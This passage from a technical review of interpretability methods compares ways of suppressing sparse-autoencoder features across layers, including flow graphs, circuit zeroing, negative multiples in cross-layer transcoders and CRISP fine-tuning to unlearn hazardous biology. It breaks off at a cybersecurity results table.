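Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much cosine matching misses in one layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They looked for triples in which a residual stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a target feature after the layer. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. The effect was strong in 70.2% of triples where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared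 with 14.5% of all triples. But in 88.0% of the 38,125 triples with a strong effect, neither the MLP feature nor the residual stream feature reached that similarity with the target.

Cosine matching therefore usually finds real causes, but it misses most of them. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the share of strong triples without a close match was lower, at 53.6%. These percentages aren't the error rate of a flow graph, because the test removed only MLP features. Cosine matching should do better on features that the residual stream carries forward unchanged.

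Researchers can also build links between features during training. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features at each layer to predict those at the next. Across eight models, they report stronger correspondence between adjacent layers than with comparable autoencoders. CircuitSteer also uses a graph, but finds the links from data.

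### Removing a physics theme

For the removal experiment, Laptev and colleagues chose the theme "scientific concepts and entities", which covers particles, black holes, gravitation and similar subjects. They started from ten features with labels such as gravity, dark matter, physical laws and quantum theory, and built flow graphs from them. The model then continued one prompt for 96 tokens, with random sampling. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme. With both ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score is

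removal score = (1 − topic presence) × coherence

Suppose the unedited text gets 4 out of 5 for topic and 5 out of 5 for coherence, for a score of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An edit that lowers the topic rating to 1 and coherence to 4 scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Gibberish scores close to zero, although it would look like successful forgetting on a hazardous-knowledge exam. The score measures only whether the model brings up physics, so a model that writes fluently about cooking gets full marks even if it could still answer any physics question.

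They compared three edits:

- rescaling only the ten starting features
- rescaling the flow graph's features at one layer
- rescaling the flow graph's features at every layer from 0 up to a chosen layer

Both edits that used the graph scored better than editing the starting features alone, and the cumulative edit scored best. The graph-based edits were also less sensitive to the choice of r.

The graph's advantage over the ten starting features doesn't show that several layers are better than one, because those features already come from several layers, including 3, 18, 20, 21 and 22. The graph mainly adds more features. The comparison also favours the graph because Laptev and colleagues report its best layer for each r, while rescaling the starting features involves no choice of layer. If 26 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would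 be expected to be about two standard deviations above the true value.

The single-layer and cumulative edits both benefit from that choice, which makes comparing them fairer. They still differ greatly in size. With one residual stream feature per layer in each of ten graphs, a single-layer edit changes at most 10 of these features, while a cumulative edit through layer 12 changes up to 130.

### Which way r runs

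Laptev and colleagues write that a larger r improves removal and moves the best single layer towards the start of the model. This seems to conflict with the definition in their appendix, where r = 1 leaves a feature unchanged and r = 0 removes it. Under that definition, removal requires r below 1, and within that range a larger r is a weaker edit. They call rescaling "positive" when r is 1 or more and "negative" when it is lower, so r = 0.5 counts as negative rescaling even though the coefficient is positive.

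In this remark, "larger" probably refers to the size of a negative coefficient, so that −10 counts as larger than −2. This fits the discussion by Laptev and colleagues, which associates large adjustments with strong reductions. Strong removal would then work best at early layers, and mild removal would work about equally well across many layers. Taken literally, the remark would instead mean that milder removal scored better. That is possible if strongly negative coefficients ruined coherence, but the improvement must disappear as r approaches 1, where the model is unedited.

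In *CLaS-Bench*, vectors that worked well at later layers badly damaged coherence at early ones, so a preference for strong early edits would be surprising. Those edits added a language rather than removing a topic, so the two results could both be right. But the sign ambiguity makes the physics experiment a poor guide to choosing a coefficient for a given layer.

### Many small edits or simply more edits

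Laptev and colleagues attribute the cumulative result to the size of each edit. Strongly reducing a feature at one layer may take a large change, which can push the activations away from anything the model normally produces. If the features that contribute to it are known, a researcher can reduce each of them a little instead.

This works in a simple case where a feature has the value 6, a threshold of 1 and the same direction at every layer, and the layers in between add nothing back. Rescaling by r = 0.5 at three successive layers lowers the value to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the feature stops firing. A single edit needs r = 0.125 to reach the same value. Both methods move the final vector by 5.25, but with the cumulative edit, the earliest edited layers have the advantage of passing on a less altered vector.

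However, the cumulative edit removes more in total at the same r. At r = 0.5, the single edit leaves 3 and the three edits together leave 0.75. If the single edit is too weak, the cumulative edit will score better whether or not small steps are gentler.

At r = 0 or below, the first edit in this example already turns the feature off, so later edits help only if write-back restores it or if the later features differ enough from the first to stay active. Because the matches are imperfect and there are ten starting features, later edits probably still have plenty to remove. The better score would then come from covering more of the topic rather than from making smaller changes to the activations.

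They also suggest that removing the topic early gives later layers time to recover general linguistic information. This could explain why coherence stays good after an early edit, but later layers might also recover physics. In their appendix, they argue that fully removing a feature would require activations like those of a model in which neither the feature nor its ancestors had ever been active. Cumulative editing comes closer to this than a single late edit, because it removes the ancestors before later layers can use them. But it also removes any feature that the graph wrongly shows as an ancestor.

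A fairer test would compare edits to one layer with edits to several, using the same total number of features and adjusting r until the topic was equally rare in both outputs. If the text were then more coherent with several layers, that would directly support the explanation based on small edits. The test would also need several prompts and themes to show that the result isn't particular to physics, since some topics have much cleaner graphs than others.

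### Amplifying a topic

When Laptev and colleagues amplified topics instead, cumulative editing usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. They tested anger, mental health, weddings and religion, starting each graph from one feature at layer 12. They cut the graph where the similarity between successive residual stream features fell below 0.5, and dropped MLP and attention features with similarity below 0.15. The model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens.

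These edits didn't use r. They added each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a strength s, to every token. For cumulative runs, they tried three ways of setting the strength at layer l:

- constant: s at every layer
- linear: from s at the graph's first layer down to 1 at its last
- exponential: s × e^(−0.05l)

They chose the final value of 1 and the decay rate of 0.05 by generating a few texts and judging them by hand. For a graph from layer 5 to layer 20 with s = 8 and one feature per layer, the strengths would be:

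| Schedule | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Sum over 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| Linear | 8 | 4.7 | 1 | 72 |
| Exponential | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 70 |

If all the directions coincide and the model cancels none of the pushes, even the two decreasing schedules move the activations about nine times as far as a single push of 8. The total strength of the edit could therefore explain the loss of coherence, and a single-layer edit of the same total strength might do at least as much damage.

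The removal experiment also changes features by a different rule from the amplification experiment. Removal rescales them, so successive interventions have less effect as the topic disappears, while amplification adds a fixed vector to every token whether or not the topic is present. The amplification result is therefore stronger evidence against stacking unconditional negative clamps than the removal result is for it.

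A smaller amplification test gives some support to the flow graph without relying on cumulative editing. For the theme "research methodology and experimentation", all ten starting features were at layer 12 or later, but editing linked features at layer 5 worked best. For the cumulative run, Laptev and colleagues lowered s to 3 and used a much steeper decay, e^(−0.25l). With one feature per layer, about 78% of the total push would fall in layers 0 to 5, so this run was mostly an early-layer edit. They caution that they did not tune these settings properly and that better ones might change the conclusion.

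## Suppressing whole circuits: zeroing in one method, negative multiples in another

Laptev and colleagues linked features by the similarity of their decoder directions, which misses most of a feature's causes. Researchers can instead select features by their estimated effect on the output. These features and the connections between them form a circuit, a set of components at different layers that jointly produce one behaviour. Two groups have tested circuits by suppressing features across layers. Marks, Rager and colleagues set features to zero in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Researchers at Anthropic often found zeroing too weak and multiplied features by negative numbers instead.

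### Finding a circuit by its effect on the output

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. These autoencoders fail to reproduce 1–15% of the variance, and the method treats each reconstruction error as a possible part of the circuit.

The search starts from a number m that measures the behaviour. For grammatical agreement after "The teacher", m can be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when that feature alone takes the value it has on a second prompt, here "The teachers". Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so they estimate it:

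indirect effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the feature) × (new value − old value)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all features at once. When there is no natural second prompt, the new value is zero, and the estimate becomes −z times the slope. Apart from the sign, this is the score that Farrell and colleagues used to pick biology features by attribution. A slope at a single point underestimates the effect of the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues combine slopes from ten points between the old and new values.

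Features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold enter the circuit. The strength of a connection between two features is estimated by multiplying the slope of m with respect to the later feature, the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the earlier feature's change in value. Any effect that passes through features in between is then subtracted.

In one example, the model has to choose the verb after "The athlete that the managers like". The circuit has 86 components. Some features detect whether the subject is singular, some detect the boundaries of the clause about the managers, and some promote singular or plural verbs.

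Across four agreement tasks, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues also removed the circuit while keeping everything else, and found that removing a few components eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. They set the removed features to their average values, not to zero or below. So an edit can disable a behaviour without reversing any feature, provided it covers the right features at several layers.

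### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used circuits to change what a classifier relies on. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), finds the classifier's circuit and zeroes each feature in it that a person judges irrelevant to the task. As an optional last step, they train the edited classifier further on the original data.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

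The circuit had 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. Zeroing the 55 features required no labels from the balanced test set.

The table gives accuracy in percent. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers are no better than chance at predicting gender.

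| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Best 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
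| Best 55 features | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because the four groups are equal in size. The average for the groups seen in training is profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50, and the average for the other two is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50.

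The concept bottleneck baseline classifies each biography only by how closely its activations match a list of named concepts. The two "best 55" rows use the balanced labels to find the units that contribute most to predicting gender, which gives them an advantage over SHIFT. SHIFT still matches the best 55 features on profession and gender, so the human judgements were about as good as the labels. The worst-group figure of 62.9% for those features must be an error, because the averages in the same row would require another group to have an accuracy above 100%.

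Zeroing lowered the classifier's score on male professors and female nurses by about seven points. The classifier trained on balanced labels scores almost the same on those groups, so most of this loss comes from no longer using gender.

Retraining lowered gender accuracy slightly further, to 52.0%, and raised profession accuracy by 4.6 points. It could have restored the bias, because it used the same skewed data, in which gender still predicted every label. But the classifier seems to have had few usable cues to gender left, and retraining repaired much of its use of the remaining features.

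### Why zeroing was enough

The edit was meant to make the classifier ignore gender, so zero is the right value for the gender features. Suppose a positive score means "professor" and a negative score means "nurse". A female professor's biography contributes +2 through features about her work and −3 through features about gender, so the classifier labels her a nurse. Setting the gender features to zero raises her score from −1 to +2, which gives the correct label. A male professor's score falls from +5 to +2, so his label is still correct.

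Multiplying the gender features by −1 would give the female professor a score of +5 but the male professor a score of −1. The classifier would then misclassify male professors instead of female ones. Clamping the features to a fixed negative value could do similar harm.

Marks and colleagues also chose features in a way that favoured zeroing. They estimated how much zeroing each feature would affect this classifier, so features that made little difference tended to stay out of the circuit. They also searched every layer and component type, which lets one edit remove several copies of the same information. In the 2024 biology sweep, by contrast, Farrell and colleagues zeroed one feature and left any related features active.

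Removing hazardous knowledge from a chat model is much harder than editing this classifier. The classifier only chooses between two professions, and correct evidence about the profession remains after the edit. A person can also read through 67 features, which isn't practical for a topic spread over thousands. The experiment measured only classification, so it doesn't show how much the edit would increase loss on ordinary text.

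### Zeroing whole sets of features in larger models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether zeroing a task's circuit harms that task in particular. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and completing a sentence with the right name. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the examples. They zeroed the whole circuit at once and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

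They mainly studied individual neurons and larger components (attention heads and whole MLPs) in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the tests with Gemma Scope features, following Marks and colleagues. One control zeroes a random set of the same size and composition from outside the circuit. Another zeroes the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by zeroing another task's circuit

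If zeroing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and zeroing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 25 points. Other tasks' circuits are a stricter control than random features because they also consist of units the model uses heavily.

The feature circuits had an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons and none for the larger components. Zeroing a set of features can therefore do selective damage, but features are no better than neurons by this measure. A large gap doesn't mean that other tasks are unharmed. If zeroing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 90 points and zeroing each of the other circuits lowers it by 62, the gap is 28 even though every edit ruins the task.

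Zeroing did not work for every task. Across the five models, removing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged, and removing the Boolean logic circuits did little more damage than removing random sets. In Gemma 2 2B, removing feature circuits had about the same effect, relative to random sets, as removing neuron circuits on every task, so feature circuits probably share these weaknesses. Opposing components, like those Ahmad and colleagues found in GPT-2's circuit for a similar name task, may partly explain why zeroing failed.

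A fixed list also leaves out most of the units that matter on a particular prompt. A task's circuit included a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for any one example, and features were only slightly more consistent. Choosing features separately for each prompt, as Ding and colleagues do, avoids this.

The attribution method affects the list too. Li and Subramani compared two methods that both use a backward pass. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. The circuit found for addition therefore depends partly on how a researcher looks for it, so a failure to suppress addition by zeroing one such circuit is weak evidence that zeroing doesn't work.

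### Removing story features at every layer

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, chose features by correlation instead of attribution. They attached autoencoders to the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored 13,530 short texts for narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story, such as characters and a sequence of events. They selected features whose average activation on a text had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the text's narrativity score.

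They removed the contributions of all the selected features together and measured the rise in next-token prediction loss on 394 other texts, which people had rated. The correlations below are between each text's rise in loss and its narrativity.

| Model | Features removed | Share of all features | Correlation, selected features | Correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 0.2% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
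| Gemma 2 2B | 2,529 | 0.6% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

These figures show which texts lost the most, not how much they lost. Some of the correlation also comes from how the features were selected. Liu and colleagues chose features with higher values on stories, so zeroing them is a larger edit on stories and would probably do more damage there even if the features had no special role in storytelling.

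The random sets match the selected ones only in number. Most features rarely fire, but a feature whose average activation tracks narrativity across short texts has to fire in many of them. Removing random features is therefore likely to be a much smaller edit. Hoang and colleagues handled this better in their one-layer experiment by matching random features to the selected ones on how often and how strongly they fire.

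The tests on other tasks are better evidence. Removing the selected features hurt Gemma and Llama more than removing random features did, both at choosing the ending of a story and at answering questions about personal narratives. Accuracy on an elementary science test did not fall as much. Removing the selected features also made the models' responses to prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher" substantially less story-like, again more than removing random features did.

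Liu and colleagues generated this text with contrastive search, a way of choosing tokens that discourages repetition, because the base models otherwise produced many broken outputs. This could hide some of the edit's damage to fluency.

In Gemma 2 2B, the edit zeroed an average of about 97 features per layer. The biology experiments clamped at most 50 features, at one layer. Zeroing may work here because the edit covers many features across many layers, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with zeroing the same number of features at a single layer.

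### Features that write to several layers

The Anthropic experiments use a different kind of feature. An autoencoder reproduces the activation it reads, while a transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the prediction for layer L as

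predicted MLP output at L = sum, over all features at layers up to L, of (feature value × the feature's decoder vector for L)

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has one value on each token but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. This helps when a model repeats the same information at many layers. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen belongs to, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features at layer 1.

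Suppressing one such feature therefore edits many layers at once. The researcher chooses a single multiplier instead of tuning a separate strength for every layer, and the trained decoder vectors determine the size of the change at each layer. However, a feature that writes directly to ten layers may represent what is actually a chain, in which each layer responds to the one before. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the Copenhagen example, where the chain includes Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other.

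They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for each model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the research model and 21.7% on Haiku. For each prompt, they used the transcoder features to draw a graph that estimates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They grouped related features by hand and tested the graph by suppressing whole groups in the original model.

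### Negative multiples and constrained patching

To suppress a group of features, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each feature's value by a number M. M is the rescaling coefficient r, applied here to the feature's contribution at each layer. Setting M = 0 removes the feature. M = −1 changes each MLP output by twice as much as removal does, and M = −5 changes it by six times as much.

Applying this change at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 4 units along some direction through the layer-2 MLP and another 4 through the layer-3 MLP, which adds its 4 only because it reads the 4 from layer 2. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 4 from the output at layer 2, leaving 0. The layer-3 MLP then adds nothing, but the researcher still subtracts 4 there, so the total is −4 instead of 0.

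With M = −1, the researcher subtracts 8 at each layer. Layer 2 now adds −4. The MLP at layer 3 copies that −4, and subtracting another 8 leaves −12 at layer 3. The total across the two layers is −16, twice the intended −8.

Constrained patching prevents this. Ameisen and colleagues record the MLP outputs from an unedited run, apply the changes to them, and hold the results fixed throughout a chosen range of layers. In the example, M = 0 gives 0 + 0 and M = −1 gives −4 − 4. The model runs normally only after the last edited layer, but they keep the attention patterns from the unedited run.

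This also prevents the interactions that make repeated clamps add up or that trigger write-back within the edited range. That is useful for testing a particular connection but makes the results a poor guide to a deployed edit, where each layer would respond to changes at earlier ones.

The result depends on where the range ends, because a short range leaves out some of the layers a feature writes to, and a long one fixes the outputs of later features that should respond. In one experiment, the researchers expected suppression to have the greatest effect with a range ending before layer 13, because the features that respond to the suppression begin there. For their main tests on that prompt, they chose the range that most reduced the model's preference for its answer, so the reported effects are close to the largest each group could produce.

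### Suppressing an acronym

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for their initials, which then activate features that promote "DAG".

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for each word with M = −1, the features for its initial became less active. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the activity of features that promote "DA" followed by another letter. The graph predicts these connections.

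Suppressing the group that promotes an "A" in second place had a minor effect on the answer at a multiple of −1, but a clear effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect at −1 partly to the group's size, since it contains one feature and the group for an initial "D" contains six. That one feature also affects the answer mainly through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed parts of Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59, again at −1. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the final 8, but the same pattern didn't hold when they suppressed the features for the final 9. The answer was then 91, rather than the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would give. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The separation between the final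 digit and the approximate size is better supported than any account of how the edited model reached 98.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to "the capital of the state containing Dallas", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Multiplying the Dallas features by a negative number made the Texas features less active and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing features that promote naming a capital made the model produce words that aren't capitals. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

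Such specific errors are much stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because a strong intervention that just broke the model would be unlikely to make it output the capital of California. The examples are selected, though, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

They also tested where in the text an edit works, using a couplet Haiku was writing whose second line ends in "rabbit". They suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", one token position at a time. The edit affected the final word only when they applied it at the line break before the second line, where the planning features are active. An edit triggered by the word "rabbit" appearing in the text would therefore have come too late.

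### Why removal often fell short

Ameisen and colleagues write that they often had to use negative multiples, because setting features to zero did not meaningfully change the model's answer. They suspect their edits capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features do what the graph suggests.

Elsewhere, the paper describes several ways this can happen. The transcoder doesn't reproduce everything the MLPs do, so some of the mechanism lies in the reconstruction error. The edited range may leave out some layers that a feature writes to. Several features can also share one role. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so zeroing any one feature that promotes "during" would do nothing on the prompts where it is inactive.

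A simple calculation shows why a negative multiple can make up for missing features. Suppose "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 5 logits, and a group of features contributes 3 of those 5. If the response is linear, suppressing the group by M changes the lead to

5 − (1 − M) × 3

Zeroing leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same, while M = −1 makes the lead −1 and changes the answer. In general, the answer changes when the group contributes more than 1/(1 − M) of the lead, which is all of it for zeroing (M = 0), half for M = −1, and a sixth for M = −5.

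If the answer changes only at −5, the group therefore supplied between a sixth and a half of the lead, assuming the response is still linear at that strength. Ahmad and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful. Reporting the weakest multiple that changes the answer would be more informative than reporting one strong multiple that does.

### What the two edits establish about a circuit

Zeroing tests how much the model depends on what the features contribute on a particular input. If accuracy falls much further than with well-matched controls, the model was using that contribution. If accuracy doesn't fall, the features may be unimportant, or other components may supply enough of the same information. A negative multiple tests whether the model responds predictably to those features. It can reveal the role of a feature that supplies only part of the answer, but it doesn't show that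 the model would fail without it.

Zeroing a feature can change later features without changing the model's answer, and measuring those features can reveal the effect. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later features responded. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Zeroing might also have confirmed several connections in the acronym circuit if they had measured those connections instead of trying to change the output.

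Zeroing suits a developer who wants a model to ignore something, while stopping a particular answer may take a negative multiple. But the effects of a stronger edit are harder to predict. Ameisen and colleagues compared the changes an edit caused in the original model with those predicted from its transcoder features. Even one layer after the edit, the cosine similarity was only about 0.8, and the errors grew considerably over later layers.

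None of the inhibition experiments measured whether suppression degraded the model's output on unrelated text. The researchers chose the features for a single prompt and suppressed them on that prompt. A developer who multiplied the Texas features by −5 in every conversation would also affect answers about Houston, oil and the Alamo wherever those features fire.

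## Training a model to keep features silent at several layers: CRISP

Every feature edit described so far acts while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the weights, by fine-tuning the model until the features for an unwanted topic stop firing on text about that topic. The method, Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections, works on features at 6 to 13 layers at once and needs no clamp values.

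### Selecting the features

At each layer, Ashuach and colleagues count the tokens in the forget set on which each feature fires and subtract the count for the retain set. They keep the k features with the largest differences, then drop any feature whose total activation on the forget set is less than three times its total on the retain set.

Suppose a feature fires on 5,000 forget tokens and 1,000 retain tokens, with the same average value on both. The difference is 4,000 and the ratio is 5, so the feature can stay. A very common feature that fires on 90,000 forget tokens and 80,000 retain tokens has a larger difference, 10,000, but its ratio of about 1.1 rules it out. It still takes one of the k places, so a layer can end up with fewer than k features.

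For biology, the forget set consists of research abstracts on expert-level virology, and the retain set consists of abstracts on general biology. Some of the top ten features at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B are labelled as viral infections, vaccines and the pandemic, but others are labelled as economic inequality, financial crises and flowers. Ashuach and colleagues examined two of these features and found that the flower feature also fires on text about viral genomes, and the financial-crisis feature on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks.

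A runtime clamp that acts wherever the financial-crisis feature fires would also disturb economic news. CRISP should be safer because it trains the model to silence the feature only on virology text. But the retain set contains no economic news, so nothing in the training specifically protects such text.

### The three losses

Ashuach and colleagues train with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to them. Two of the losses are

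unlearning loss = average over forget tokens and selected features of (zᵢ + λc)

retention loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here zᵢ is the value of a selected feature, c is the average value of all the autoencoder's features on that token, and λ is a constant between 10 and 50. The vectors h and h₀ are the residual stream in the trained and the original model. Both losses are averages over the chosen layers. The coherence loss has the same form as the retention loss but applies only to the final layer, on 20 short explanations of harmless subjects such as how vaccines work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these. The total is

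total loss = 0.01 × unlearning + 0.99 × retention + 0.01 × coherence

The λc term makes CRISP less selective than it first appears, because the loss as printed rewards the model for weakening every feature that fires on virology text, including those that weren't selected. The Gemma biology run used k = 30 and λ = 30, with about 16,000 features per layer. If all 30 features survive the ratio test, lowering one of them by 1 on a token reduces that token's loss by 1/30 + 30/16,000, or about 0.035. Lowering any other feature by 1 reduces it by about 0.0019. A selected feature therefore counts about 19 times as much, but few selected features fire on any one token. If 59 features fire and 2 of them are selected, lowering each of the other 57 by 1 reduces the loss by 0.107 in total, compared with 0.070 for the 2 selected features.

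### Conditional zeroing without a gate

The encoder never outputs a negative value, so a selected feature's term in the unlearning loss is lowest when the feature is silent on the forget set, and pushing the feature below zero would not reduce that term further. The retention loss is lowest when nothing changes on the retain set. A model that achieved both would behave much as if a developer had zeroed the features on virology text and left all other text alone.

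The finished model runs without an autoencoder or gate, so its changed weights have to distinguish virology from general biology. Like a runtime gate, they can produce both false positives and false negatives. Unlike a gate, CRISP has no threshold that a developer can adjust after seeing too many false positives.

Silencing a feature through training is also less restrictive than zeroing it. Zeroing subtracts exactly z·d, while training can make any change that brings the encoder's score below the threshold. For example, it can add something the encoder weights negatively and leave the original content in place. A silent feature is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Ashuach and colleagues report exam scores and text quality, but not how often the selected features still fire after training.

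### How training sets the strength at each layer

CRISP accounts for interactions between layers by measuring every layer's features in the same edited model.

Suppose a feature scores 6 at layer A and at a later layer B, with a threshold of 1 at both, and training lowers the score by u just before A. The layers in between restore half of u. A's feature falls silent when u reaches 5, but B's score is still 3.5, so B's part of the loss keeps pushing until u reaches 10. If the layers restored nothing, both features would fall silent at 5 and the pressure from them would stop there. In neither case does anyone have to choose the number. (The first case leaves the amount at A at −4, so CRISP can overshoot zero at an early layer when that is what it takes to silence a later one.)

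Ashuach and colleagues tune five settings, however many layers there are: the set of layers, k, λ, the learning rate, and the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how complex the correction can be.

Joint training can still miss backup features because Ashuach and colleagues select features from the unedited model. The λc term may catch some of them by accident.

### Which layers, and how many

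The paper's Appendix F offers two sets of layers for each model. For Gemma 2 2B they are every second layer from 4 to 14 or from 4 to 20, and for Llama 3.1 8B every second layer from 4 to 18 or from 4 to 28. An automated search tried 200 configurations per method and picked the best on validation questions. These were the winners for CRISP:

| Model and topic | Layers with selected features | k per layer | Most features in total |
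|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, biology | 6 (4 to 14) | 30 | 180 |
| Gemma, cybersecurity | 6 (4 to 14) | 50 | 300 |
| Llama, biology | 13 (4 to 28) | 10 | 130 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 8 (4 to 18) | 50 | 400 |

The search changed other settings along with the layers, so the table doesn't show that six layers are better than nine for Gemma. The paper and its appendices include no ablation that varies only the number of layers, and no configuration used a single layer. CRISP's results therefore can't show whether covering several layers helps.

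CRISP measures features at layers spread over much of the network, but training only changes weights in layers 3 to 9, because earlier unlearning work had found early layers more effective. To silence a feature at layer 28 of Llama, training has to change weights in layer 9 or earlier in a way that still affects the feature after 19 layers of unchanged weights.

### Results on biology

Ashuach and colleagues compare CRISP with RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, and with ELM, which trains the model to treat the unwanted topic as it would a harmless alternative. They use the base versions of both language models. They measure retained biology by the score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated fluency from 0 to 2 on continuations of 100 prompts about subjects in or near the target field.

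| Model and method | WMDP-bio | Retained biology | MMLU | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unedited | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 56.60 |
| Llama, ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 33.93 |
| Llama, RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 52.51 |
| Llama, CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 60.10 |
| Gemma, unedited | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 54.37 |
| Gemma, ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 22.13 |
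| Gemma, RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 51.91 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 56.70 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of five numbers: 100 minus the WMDP score, the two other exam scores, and ratings of the text's fluency and how well it stays on its subject, both rescaled to 100.

On Llama, CRISP removes about 86% of the model's advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions and lowers its score on the biology it should retain by 2.7 points, compared with 9.1 for RMU. That is a good result for such closely related subjects, but fluency falls by 38%. On Gemma, fluency falls by only 14%, but RMU and ELM both remove slightly more hazardous knowledge than CRISP does.

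ELM's poor results should be read with some caution. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced ELM, reports near-random WMDP scores and more fluent text than RMU's, as measured by perplexity. Ashuach and colleagues find that ELM's text is less fluent than RMU's on biology. They chose each method's settings by forgetting, retention and MMLU, not fluency, so they may have picked a version of ELM that writes unusually badly. Asked to continue a sentence about viral replication, that version of Llama wrote "blah blah blah" and then wrote that it would change the subject. The CRISP version gave an ordinary explanation of how viruses use host cells.

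The standard deviations of the fluency ratings would help to judge these gaps, but some of those in the paper are impossible for ratings of 0, 1 and 2. For example, ratings that average 0.14 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.35, but the paper gives 0.19.

### Results on cybersecurity and Harry Potter

| Model and method | WMDP-cyber | Retained computer science | MMLU | Fluency | Overall |
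|---|---|---|---|---|---|
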